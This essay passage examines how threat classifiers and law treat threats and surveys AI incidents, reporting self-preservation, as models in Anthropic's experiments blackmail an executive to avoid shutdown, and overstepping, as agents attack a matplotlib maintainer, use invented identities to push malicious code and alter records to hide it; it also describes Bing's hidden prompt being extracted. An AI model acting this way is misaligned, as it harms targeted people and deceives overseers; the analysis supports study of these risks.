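The phrase "enable, encourage, or endorse" fits the drafted letter, because the chatbot helps a tenant threaten his landlord. It fits the hostile assistant poorly, because "I am going to find you and hurt you" is itself a threat and doesn't help or urge anyone else to make one. A guard model might well flag the sentence anyway, since language models apply categories less literally than lawyers do. But whoever wrote the category seems to have had in mind a user who wants help with a crime, rather than an assistant that threatens its user.

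### ThreatCore: relabelling the old data

Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi (2026), in *ThreatCore*, found little agreement among earlier researchers about what counts as a threat. One early definition required an aggressor, a violent verb and a specific target, while others included threats of legal action. In many datasets, threats were a minor subcategory of hate speech or insult.

One group of researchers defines a threat as a statement "intended to announce harm, injury, or punishment to a target", mainly to intimidate the target or coerce them into doing or not doing something. They sorted texts into explicit threats, implicit threats and non-threats. An implicit threat conveys an intent to harm without direct violent words such as "kill", and may depend on metaphor or outside context.

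The team gathered texts from public datasets. Earlier researchers had labelled nearly all of these texts as threats or violence. Two annotators, a doctoral candidate and a master's student, then relabelled every text independently. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.91, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Bruni and colleagues rejected more than half of the collection as not being threats. They rejected 325 of the 1,457 "threats" in Jigsaw's data and 453 of 666 in a Twitter dataset of veiled hate speech. In another Twitter dataset, they rejected 1,100 of 1,193 "non-sexist threats", most of which were merely insulting or abusive. The biggest change was on Telegram, where earlier researchers had labelled 4,658 messages as "judicial threats" and Bruni and colleagues counted only 148 of these as threats.

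Many of the "judicial threats", which made up about half of all the rejected texts, were slogans such as "Lock her up!". The researcher who named that category presumably wanted it to include calls for legal punishment, so rejecting these slogans doesn't show that the earlier labellers were careless. The Jigsaw figure is more worrying, because more than a fifth of the examples failed even though Perspective's definition of a threat is narrow and similar to the one in *ThreatCore*. Earlier labellers may also have missed some threats, which the exercise could not find because the annotators did not check the millions of comments already labelled harmless.

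Bruni and colleagues define a threat as requiring an intent to cause harm, which they say separates it from mere abuse. But the annotators had only the texts and could not question the writers or find out what they did next, so they recorded whether each text conveyed an intent. A kappa of 0.91 shows that two people using the same guidelines agreed closely on how to read the texts, but it is not evidence of what any writer intended.

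Perspective likewise defines a threat by whether a text "describes" an intention. In legal terms, these labels concern what the statement conveys, not the speaker's mental state.

The annotators also seem to have applied the definition loosely. They classed "He needs to be tortured" as an explicit threat, although the sentence contains no demand and does not specify who would do the torturing.

### ThreatCore: what the classifiers found

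Implicit threats made up only about 5% of the relabelled texts, too few for a good test, so Bruni and colleagues had language models write more examples. They used Grok-3 where they could, but safety filters restricted its output, so they used a small model on their own computers for explicit threats. After the same two annotators checked the results, the dataset contained 21,764 texts. Language models wrote more than four fifths of its implicit threats, so the scores for that class mostly show how well a classifier recognises veiled threats written by a model rather than a person.

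The table gives the share of each class that a system labelled correctly. For the language models, it shows the results for the best of five wordings of the instructions.

| System | Explicit threats | Implicit threats | Non-threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API, cut-off 0.7 | 22.1% | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| ModernBERT, a general text classifier | 40.2% | 90.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 77.0% | 77.7% | 65.8% |
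| GPT-4o mini | 73.7% | 83.9% | 56.2% |
| Grok-3 | 56.8% | 60.7% | 83.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 73.4% | 45.6% | 85.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.9% | 74.1% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.1% | 89.1% | 32.2% |
| Phi-4 14B, after identifying actor, action and victim | 67.4% | 90.6% | 79.5% |

Perspective almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed nearly four fifths of the explicit threats and almost all the implicit ones. A lower cut-off would have caught more threats and raised more false alarms, but the paper reports results only for a cut-off of 0.7. ModernBERT, by contrast, classified nearly everything as a threat.

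The language models did much better than Perspective at detecting threats, although they often mislabeled hostile posts as threats. Several flagged "All the FBI should be put in prison", for example. They could also miss violent wording with unusual spelling, such as a call to shoot non-binary people written with stretched-out letters.

For the last row of the table, the model had to identify who would do the harm, what the harm was and who would suffer it before classifying a text. This extra step made Phi-4 the best system overall and helped most of the other models, but made GPT-oss slightly worse. The improvement makes sense because a threat differs from a warning or a prediction mainly in who controls the harm, and this step makes the model look for that person.

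Two features of the test make the language models look worse than they would in ordinary use. A model got no credit for calling an explicit threat implicit, even though a moderator would have received the alert either way. Almost all the non-threats were texts that somebody had labelled as threats, so the false-alarm rates come from unusually hostile material rather than everyday comments.

The models were also small or already dated when the paper appeared in May 2026. *ThinkingGuard* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on a different task, which was to find hazards that only become apparent when an image and a text are considered together. Specialised moderation tools, including OpenAI's, averaged below 0.25 out of 1, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.64 and 0.68. General-purpose models seem to have an advantage wherever the harm has to be inferred, but a score of about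 two thirds is too low to base automatic decisions on.

### Classifiers and the law, element by element

Classifiers and courts define the target of a threat similarly. American law requires a threat against a particular person or group, and Perspective's definition refers to an individual or group. *ThreatCore* also includes organisations and countries. But a classifier can't establish from the text whether the target exists. In the horror-story case, "you" is both the user and a character she asked for, and the sentence about the man on the stairs reads the same in either role. MLCommons addresses this with an exception that lets characters in a narrative say what the system may not say in conversation. To apply the exception, a labeller or guard model needs the request as well as the sentence.

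The definitions differ more on the kind of harm. Perspective's covers pain, injury and violence, which is roughly what American law covers as true threats. It leaves out the threats to reputation, property or finances that other laws cover. *ThreatCore*'s definition is wider than the American one because it includes punishment. The debt caller's false warning of arrest would arguably meet it, since the voice agent announces a punishment to make the debtor pay, whereas "Lock her up!" coerces nobody.

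No classifier definition has anything like the legal requirement that a threat be a serious expression of intent to do harm. A high score means only that the model is more confident of the label, though people sometimes treat it as a sign of a serious threat. A crude and obviously empty "I'll kill you" may easily score higher than a careful threat from someone who means it. In OpenAI's category, "serious harm" refers to the harm itself, not to whether the speaker sounds serious.

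The gap has narrowed in how classifiers handle context. Perspective scores a short text by itself, and Hartmann and colleagues report that it considered only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. A guard model reads the conversation. Meta requires Llama Guard to be given the user's message when it judges a chatbot's reply, because the message helps to show what the reply means. But a guard model normally has no record of what happened outside the chat. Without the earlier texts, it would have no reason to flag the Danish stalker's "2 hours left." It would also pass Counterman's "good morning sweetheart," no matter how many of his accounts the recipient had already blocked.

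More context may not help a classifier that can't use it. In research summarised by Jigsaw, people changed a significant number of their judgements when they could see the surrounding discussion, but classifiers given the same information did no better. That research dates from around 2020, before guard models, and its findings may no longer hold. Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to take in who is speaking, who the target is and what came before, and to report when this information is missing. They acknowledge that this would require collecting more personal data about the people involved.

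These definitions do not depend on what the speaker intended or understood. The one category on OpenAI's list with "intent" in its name covers users who say they intend to harm themselves, and it too depends on what the speaker expresses. A classifier gives "I know where you live" the same score whether the sender wanted to frighten someone or had no idea how it would sound, though a court would treat the two senders differently. Because a classifier does not use the speaker's mental state, companies can run it unchanged on the output of a chatbot, which may not have a mind, and it works no better or worse than it does on human messages.

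Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* describes Perspective as a way to predict how other people are likely to perceive a comment. This sounds like an objective legal test, except that Justice Barrett's reasonable listener knows the whole context, while the crowd-worker whose label trained the classifier may have seen only one comment from a stranger.

It also matters who the labellers are. All twelve Aegis annotators lived in the United States, and eight had a background in creative writing. Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, and it scored one abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. Jigsaw, which developed Perspective, did not document who labelled the data, so outsiders can measure these differences but can't trace their cause.

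### Four sentences on which they disagree

A woman texts her sister, "I'm going to kill you if you tell Mum." The text fits Perspective's definition of a threat because it describes an intention to inflict violence. It even fits the definition in *ThreatCore*, because the violence is supposed to make the sister keep quiet. A court would ask how a reasonable person in the sister's position would take the text, and such a person would probably laugh. A good language model would probably also recognise the joke from the words "tell Mum". If the text were only "I'm going to kill you", the words alone would not distinguish it from the same sentence sent by a violent former partner.

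A man awaiting trial writes to a witness, "Your brother still walks home along the canal. It gets dark so early now." The message contains no violent word, and judging by the *ThreatCore* results, Perspective would almost certainly miss it. A language model might take it for friendly concern, as it would be if the witness's mother had sent it. The prosecutor would show the court the trial date and the sender's name, which are most of what makes the message a threat. The court would still have to decide whether the sender was aware of how the witness would take it.

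*ThreatCore* includes the sentence "He needs to be tortured," which its annotators, judging the words alone, classed as an explicit threat. An American court would probably disagree, because the speaker doesn't claim that he, or anyone he controls, will do anything. Watts said what he himself would do, and his remark was still not a true threat. In some settings, the *ThreatCore* sentence might instead be incitement.

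The fourth sentence is "Send me £2,000 by Friday or your wife sees the photographs." This is one of the easier cases for a court because it includes a demand. It fits the *ThreatCore* definition almost perfectly. It falls outside Perspective's because it doesn't threaten pain, injury or violence, and whether it meets OpenAI's depends on whether exposure counts as "serious harm". Llama Guard might catch it under the description that mentions threats and intimidation, but has less basis for doing so under the one that omits them. The blackmailing agent's email to the manager has the same structure. OpenAI says that its moderation scores cover the text an agent passes to its tools when that text appears in the conversation, so the classifier could check the email before the manager received it. But a filter set to stop only threats of violence would let it through.

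## What have AI systems done that looks like threatening?

The hostile assistant and the blackmailing agent are invented, but both have real counterparts. Since 2023, chatbots have written menacing messages to their users, models in experiments have blackmailed fictional executives, and an agent has published an attack on a real software developer by name online. Journalists called most of this threatening, but some of it was another kind of hostile speech. The incidents also differ in the message's purpose and in whether the system could have carried out the harm.

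### Bing, February 2023

Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine in early February 2023. Within days, several people had tricked it into printing its hidden instructions, which called it Sydney and described its rules as "confidential and permanent". Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, did this by posing as an OpenAI developer, and he posted about the instructions on Twitter.

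Von Hagen then asked the chatbot for its honest opinion of him, and whether it was more important to protect its rules from him or to avoid harming him. *Bing* (Willison, 2023), a post on a programmer's blog, reproduced the reply. The chatbot searched the web for von Hagen's name, found his tweet and called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It wrote that its rules mattered more than not harming him, but added, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first." It ended by asking him not to hack it again, "or I will report you to the authorities", followed by a smiling emoji.

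This was a threat, because the chatbot said it would cause harm itself if he tried again. It was probably not a true threat under American law, because reporting someone to the authorities is lawful and the chatbot never specified any other harm.

Much of the wording clearly came from von Hagen's question and the chatbot's hidden instructions. His question set the rules against his own safety, and the chatbot answered in those terms. The sentence after the threat paraphrases a hidden rule about handling harmful requests. So the message did express a goal, protecting the rules, but the chatbot got the rules from its instructions and the idea of defending them against von Hagen from his question. It also couldn't carry out the threat. According to the same instructions, its action was "limited to the chat box", so it could search the web but couldn't report anyone.

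Other users received similar messages. According to *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of its behaviour, the chatbot told a user who had tweeted about trying the same trick that it could "expose your personal information and reputation to the public". Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* reports that this kind of message came after the user had threatened to shut the chatbot down. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes an exchange in which the chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you," and then deleted its messages.

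The chatbot wrote "I can" rather than "I will" in these messages, but most people would take "I can ruin you" from an angry stranger as a threat. Although it almost certainly had none of the powers it listed, the messages could still count as threats, just as the EgyptAir hijacker's threat counted even though his explosives were fake. But the hijacker's passengers believed him, whereas many of Bing's early users were testing the chatbot and posting the results for fun.

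Some users' questions came close to requesting a threat. A journalist from Tom's Hardware asked the chatbot who had harmed it and what it wanted to do about it, and it replied that it could sue them or "harm them back in retaliation". A less contrived exchange began when a user asked for showtimes for the film *Avatar: The Way of Water*. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and the film had not come out. After a long argument, it told him to apologise or change the subject, or it would end the conversation. Ending the conversation was probably the only harm threatened in any of these messages that the chatbot could have inflicted.

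Microsoft responded on 15 February by blaming conversations of more than about 15 messages, as TweakTown's *Microsoft 'neutered' Bing Chat after its AI threatened to carry out revenge* describes. This explanation fits the *Avatar* argument and later research on how models drift from their assigned character. It doesn't fit the reply to von Hagen, which was probably the first message of the session, because it begins "Hello, this is Bing," and the hidden rules told the chatbot to introduce itself only at the start of a conversation. Willison suggested that the cause was Microsoft's reliance on written instructions, where OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human feedback. One of those instructions asked for replies that were "interesting, entertaining and engaging". Willison was guessing from outside the company, within days of the launch.

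The Bing messages can't show how often the chatbot threatened people, because users shared the strangest screenshots and not the ordinary ones. The chatbot also didn't write out any reasoning that might show whether the messages were part of a plan.

### Gemini, November 2024

A 29-year-old graduate student in Michigan was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework, with his sister beside him. Inquirer's *Google Gemini sends threatening message to student* (2024) reports that he had been asking how hard it is for older adults to earn money after retirement, and then asked the chatbot to verify a fact. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* quotes the full reply, which begins, "This is for you, human. You and only you," calls the student a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and ends, "Please die. Please."

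Both headlines call this a threatening message, but Gemini did not say that it or anyone else would harm the student. The reply is a series of insults followed by encouragement to self-harm. It is no milder for that, and the student's sister said she hadn't felt panic like that in a long time and worried about what the message might do to someone who was alone and already considering self-harm. But a law or classifier that covers only threats should exclude it, and a safety test that counted it as a threat would be measuring something other than threats.

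Google told CBS News that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses", that this one broke its policies, and that the company had acted to prevent similar ones. "Non-sensical" is an odd word for a fluent message addressed to its reader, though the message had no connection with the conversation before it.

The message has no apparent goal. It contains no demand, and insulting the student did not help with the homework or protect the chatbot from anything. Von Hagen had provoked Bing, but the published accounts of this conversation mention no provocation, and Google's statement gives no cause. The incident is therefore evidence of little beyond the fact that a widely used product could produce such a message.

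### Blackmail in a fictional company

The blackmail experiments are much more informative about goals, because researchers could choose the circumstances and repeat each test many times. The first was a test that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described in its 2025 documentation for Claude Opus 4. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the description. The researchers gave the model access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The model would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair.

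In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study, "Agentic Misalignment", of 16 models, including Claude models and others from OpenAI, Google and Meta. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes the main scenario, in which an AI system learns that an executive is having an affair and intends to shut it down that day. In runs where it resorted to blackmail, the system threatened to tell his wife and his superiors about the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic reported harmful behaviour of this general kind in models from all the developers, so it was not specific to one company's training.

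Nobody in the scenario asked for blackmail. The researchers found that models that would normally refuse harmful requests sometimes resorted to it when it was necessary to pursue their goals. Unlike Bing's message, the resulting threat could help the model achieve its goal, because it uses a secret the recipient wants to keep and demands something he can still grant. The system could also carry out the threat within the simulation by sending email.

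The researchers had arranged all of this, however. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, describes tests of this type as giving the assistant a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. A model that has been switched off can't pursue its goal, so it could blackmail someone who is about to replace it without having any general wish to survive. It would only need to pursue the assigned goal without being held back by the fact that blackmail is wrong.

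Analytics Vidhya's *AI Will Blackmail, Snitch, Even Kill For Its Hidden Agendas* reports that models behaved worse when they concluded that the situation was real than when they concluded that it was a test. If the belief caused the difference, safety tests will tend to understate how badly models behave in real use. But the comparison sorts runs by what the models wrote, which may not show what they believed. A model continuing the scenario as a thriller would also treat the events as real, because characters in thrillers do.

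The reasoning that models write before acting raises a similar difficulty, because it can look like a confession but is an incomplete record of what produced an answer. In an earlier experiment, a model that had made an illegal trade on a stock tip wrote, "I can't admit to acting on insider information," and then misled its manager. In another study, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The hint often changed the answer, but the models mentioned relying on it only 20–30% of the time. Reasoning that sets out a plan to blackmail someone is still evidence that the model represented the threat as a means to an end, though whether this amounts to intent is a separate question.

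### What critics make of the experiments

Those two examples come from *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

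A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and thrilled researchers by signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then Herb Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" had sixteen signs and consisted mostly of demands for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming: striking anecdotes, few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language that assumes the systems have minds. They mention the blackmail scenario as one of several fictional set-ups. The comparison with prompting fits this scenario well, because a story that introduces an AI system facing shutdown, and then an affair, strongly suggests blackmail as the next step. They argue that the methods are too weak to support strong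 claims either way about whether the danger is real.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a paper on finding real incidents from public sources, says that experimenters should distinguish more clearly between what a model can do (capability) and what it is inclined to do (propensity). A model that writes an effective blackmail email in a test has shown that it is capable of blackmail, but an artificial scenario is a poor guide to how inclined it would be to blackmail someone in an ordinary company. The paper still describes the behaviour found so far as concerning.

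The critics are right that the June 2025 study can't be used to estimate how likely a company's email agent is to blackmail someone. But the result isn't necessarily harmless if the model was acting out a story, because an agent that treats a real inbox as the opening of a thriller could send a threatening email to a real manager. Shanahan and colleagues foresaw this danger in 2023.

### Why newer Claude models stopped

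Anthropic's researchers came to favour an explanation close to the critics'. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether some part of Claude's training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in its safety training. Almost all of that training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When it acted as an agent in an ethical dilemma, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text and continued the prompt as a dramatic story about an AI system.

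Two results support this account. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied mainly to the character called Claude. The researchers also found that a model misbehaved less after they trained it on fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

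They also compared several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Size in tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an assistant resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the assistant explaining its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
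| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is surprising. In those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much material modelled on the test. The quality of the advice was essential. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its "constitution", Anthropic's description of the character it wants the model to have, the rate rose to 19%.

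heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. That is a large improvement, but the test has become less informative. Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios similar to the test itself. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training of this kind can hide misconduct without removing much of it. Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed almost nobody in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on those scenarios.

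*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, repeated the experiment to test a prompting method that makes a model spell out consequences and the people affected before it decides. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, every model refused to blackmail the executive, so the new method had no bad behaviour to reduce. There were apparently only three runs for each model and condition, and a model that blackmailed one time in five would still complete three runs without blackmail about half the time. Newer models may also recognise the scenario, which is now famous, so the paper calls for harder and less public ones.

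In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for such scenarios by testing 14 models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in simulated workplaces. Their main findings concern sabotage, fraud, false labels and leaks rather than threats. But in one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. The purpose came from the user, as in the drafted-letter case, but the model supplied the secret instead of the wording.

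Lynch and colleagues advise caution about all their results. They deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to the models they tested, so the frequencies describe those scenarios and not everyday use. They chose their main examples from runs in which the model did not write that it suspected a test, but they acknowledge that it might have recognised one without mentioning it.

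### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free program for drawing graphs that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026 he closed a code change proposed by an account named MJ Rathbun because the account belonged to an AI agent, and the project requires a human who understands any new code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave an agent working on their own computer with little supervision.

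On 11 February a post of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", appeared on the agent's website. Shambaugh replied in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) that the agent had researched his past contributions and personal information, accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and presented invented details as fact. The agent also linked to the post in a comment to him, writing "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It later published an apology.

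Shambaugh connected the attack with Anthropic's blackmail experiments and called it an attempt by the agent to bully its way into the software. Lynch and colleagues likewise describe it as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. The agent's goal is fairly clear, since its post came straight after the rejection and argued for accepting code from AI systems. But in the published extracts and the comment, the agent did not tell Shambaugh that anything further would happen if he refused. A blackmailer holds back a secret to bargain with it, but this agent published first, so it had already done the harm when it made its case.

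The post is therefore better described as a public attack intended to put pressure on Shambaugh. Someone in his position might still infer a threat of more to come, particularly because a second post by the agent listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned. The agent was clearly able to carry out such a threat, since it had a website and could search for information about its target, and it had already used both against his reputation.

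Responsibility for the decision is harder to establish. The agent's operator, who had set it up, came forward anonymously some days later, and The Shamblog published the account. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have said only "you should act more professional" after the agent reported the negative reaction. The agent nevertheless kept running for six days after the attack.

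The operator also published the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God", with instructions not to stand down when it was right, to call things out and to champion free speech. The agent was also instructed not to be obnoxious or leak private information, but "everything else is fair game". Nothing in the file mentions retaliation, and Shambaugh found none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines were added, so the agent may have written some of its own instructions.

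Records of the agent's activity on the code-hosting site GitHub give some independent support for this. According to an earlier post on The Shamblog, they show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. No one person could have kept this up, so a program was almost certainly running. But the records don't rule out that someone told it to retaliate during those first eight hours.

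Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI system. He supported the first explanation by pointing to how quickly the long posts appeared, their style, and the absence of attacks on anyone else. But the operator was anonymous, offered no full logs and had every reason to play down their own part. Someone also created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, although Shambaugh suspected an unconnected opportunist.

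404 Media, a technology news site, was more sceptical and wrote of an "alleged AI agent". It pointed out that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, clearly came from humans pretending to be machines. Shambaugh's figures are a careful guess by the person attacked, and nobody has verified the operator's story.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on legal responsibility for agents, divides the incident into stages and so avoids having to settle this completely. When the operator started the agent, a human chose the broad objective and left the agent to choose the means. According to the operator, the attack was one of those means, and no human confirmed it before it went out. This resembles the blackmail case, where the company never wanted its agent to blackmail its own manager.

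### Incidents later in 2026

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. Scientific American reports that during testing the agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, invented online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. According to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, the Institute found no resulting harm but said it had never before seen such risks appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

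This incident is better evidence than the matplotlib case that a model can choose to pressure a real person, because the operator was a testing institute that detected the activity on its own network. But the published accounts describe pressure and deception, not a threat, since the invented colleague urged a maintainer to hurry up without announcing any harm.

*AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. A false tip is not a threat either, because it reports a crime to the police instead of announcing harm to a target. But it shows an agent contacting the authorities, which Bing could only claim to do. If an agent with that access told someone, "I will report you," the person would have good reason to believe it.

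Headlines often describe such agents as having "gone rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects that the phrase attributes human traits to software and obscures other important issues. The objection is fair, and it also applies to "threatened" and "blackmailed" when they are used as claims about what was going on inside the machine. But both words are still accurate descriptions of a message and its likely effect on the recipient.

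Criminals are deliberately using agents for extortion. The OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026) summarizes findings by Google's security researchers that attackers around the world used agents in 2025 and 2026 to steal passwords, break into software supply chains and extort victims, with little human involvement. Agents may have done most of the stealing while people wrote the demands, or they may have done both. Either way, the attackers wanted money and could use the stolen data to carry out their threats.

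## Can a language model intend a threat?

When criminals use an AI agent for extortion, they intend the threat. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, nobody asked for a threat, so if anyone intended one, it was the model. People disagree about whether a model can intend anything, partly because they confuse several kinds of intention.

### Three intentions in one threat

A man who telephones a shopkeeper and says, "Pay me or I'll burn the place down," normally intends to say those words, to make the shopkeeper believe him, and to start the fire if he isn't paid. A speaker can have some of these intentions without the others. A bluffer wants the shopkeeper to believe him but doesn't intend to start a fire. An actor who rehearses the line without noticing that his phone has dialled the shop intends only to say the words.

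Liability under most threat laws depends on how the speaker expected the listener to take the words, not on whether the speaker would act on them, so these laws can cover someone who is bluffing. Since Counterman v. Colorado, the US Constitution has required only that the speaker be reckless about how others will take the words.

A chatbot's inability to hurt anyone doesn't rule out its making a threat. It is harder to say whether anything in the system corresponds to wanting the listener to believe its words, or to knowing that the listener might.

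### Threatening as an act

The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people do things by speaking. He separated the locutionary act (uttering the words), the illocutionary act (what the speaker does in uttering them, such as promising or warning) and the perlocutionary act (the effect on the hearer). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin*, these distinctions have become close to canonical. Threatening is an illocutionary act, so the man on the telephone has threatened the shopkeeper even if the shopkeeper laughs. Frightening him would be a perlocutionary act. Fraser (1998), in *Threatening Revisited*, notes that a speaker can never guarantee success in threatening.

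The same words can be used for different acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. The accompanying *Notes to Speech Acts* add that someone who says she will be more punctual may be predicting it, promising it or practising lines from a play.

John Searle, an American philosopher who developed Austin's work, listed the conditions for making a promise. The promise must concern something the speaker will do, and the hearer must want it done. Christensen derives a similar list for threats, except that the hearer does not want the thing done. Searle held that a sincere speaker also intends to do it, but he recognised that an insincere promise is still a promise. Someone who borrows money without intending to repay it has still promised to repay it, which is why the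 lender has a grievance. The borrower presented himself as having an intention he lacked. A bluffer does the same, so an insincere threat is still a threat. *Promises, threats, and the foundations of speech act theory* supports the comparison in its abstract, which describes the two as similar speech acts that raise the same problems.

The comparison with promises also raises a problem for chatbots. *Threats, Warnings, and Assertions*, a handbook chapter, classes an unconditional warning as an assertion but an unconditional threat as a commitment by the speaker to do something. Once the student closes the window on the hostile assistant, nothing may remain that could keep or break that commitment. The blackmailing agent, however, will still be running tomorrow with access to the same mailbox, so it could still act on its commitment.

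*Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes one group of philosophers who argue that language models can't perform speech acts, and another who think that models may be able to perform only one kind, assertions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) also treats models as able to assert. If a chatbot without access to a calendar writes "The meeting is at 3 PM", it asserts something it has no grounds for, and the user relies on it. But if a threat is a commitment, a system that can only assert could misinform people without being able to threaten them. The handbook chapter allows for one exception, "noncommittal" threats, which involve assertions. Bing's "I can blackmail you" may be one of these, since it claims an ability without stating a plan to use it.

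These disputes rest on an older one about whether a speech act depends on the speaker's intention or on social convention. *Is that a threat?* leaves the older dispute open and asks what the point of threatening is, which is reasonable when every speaker is human. The choice between intention and convention matters more when the speaker is a machine. On a convention-based account, a system could make a threat by producing the right words in the right circumstances, much as a ticket machine issues a valid ticket. On an intention-based account, the system needs something that counts as an intention.

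### The case that models intend nothing

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that models have no communicative intent and that their output is therefore not speech. They are writing about the First Amendment, and they want governments to be able to regulate AI systems without meeting the strict tests for laws that restrict speech.

They begin with objects that carry a message only because someone meant them to. A black armband worn to protest the Vietnam War was protected speech, but scraps of black cloth on a factory floor are not speech. Neither is paint spilled on a sheet of paper, even if a passer-by finds it moving. They hold that intention requires sentience and self-awareness, and that a model has neither. In their view, it picks likely words, as a parrot repeats sounds, and the reader supplies the meaning.

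Atkinson and colleagues then argue that neither developing a model nor prompting it makes someone the speaker of its output. Developers cannot know what a model will write in reply to a particular prompt, and they don't intend it to convey any particular message. The user's prompt influences the output but doesn't determine it. However, a person who takes the output and uses it does speak. In the drafted-letter case, the tenant would become the speaker when he adopts the letter as his own.

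If they are right, the hostile assistant's output is more like a false fire alarm than a threat. The law could still protect the student. A legislature could restrict such output more easily because it would not have to show that the words were a true threat. But a prosecutor relying on an ordinary threat offence would have no speaker to prosecute.

Their supporting claims that generative AI can't make significant innovations and that calculators are better at mathematics no longer hold for the strongest models of late 2026. This doesn't undermine the main argument, because a system could be brilliant at mathematics without being sentient. The argument's weakness is that there is no accepted test for sentience, so requiring it settles the matter by definition. Sentience isn't decisive in their own account either, since they deny free-speech rights even to gorillas that sign intentionally,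 on the ground that only human speech counts. That may be sound constitutional law, but it isn't evidence about what happens inside a model.

*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests another reply. If assertion requires intention and models have none, we could call their output "quasi-assertion" and still ask whether people learn from it as they do from assertion. The paper quotes a comparison with an airport loudspeaker: if an announcement is an assertion when an employee makes it, why is it not one when a computer makes it? This reply works better for information than for blame, because a passenger needs to know only whether the announcement is reliable, while a criminal court also needs to know whether anyone did wrong.

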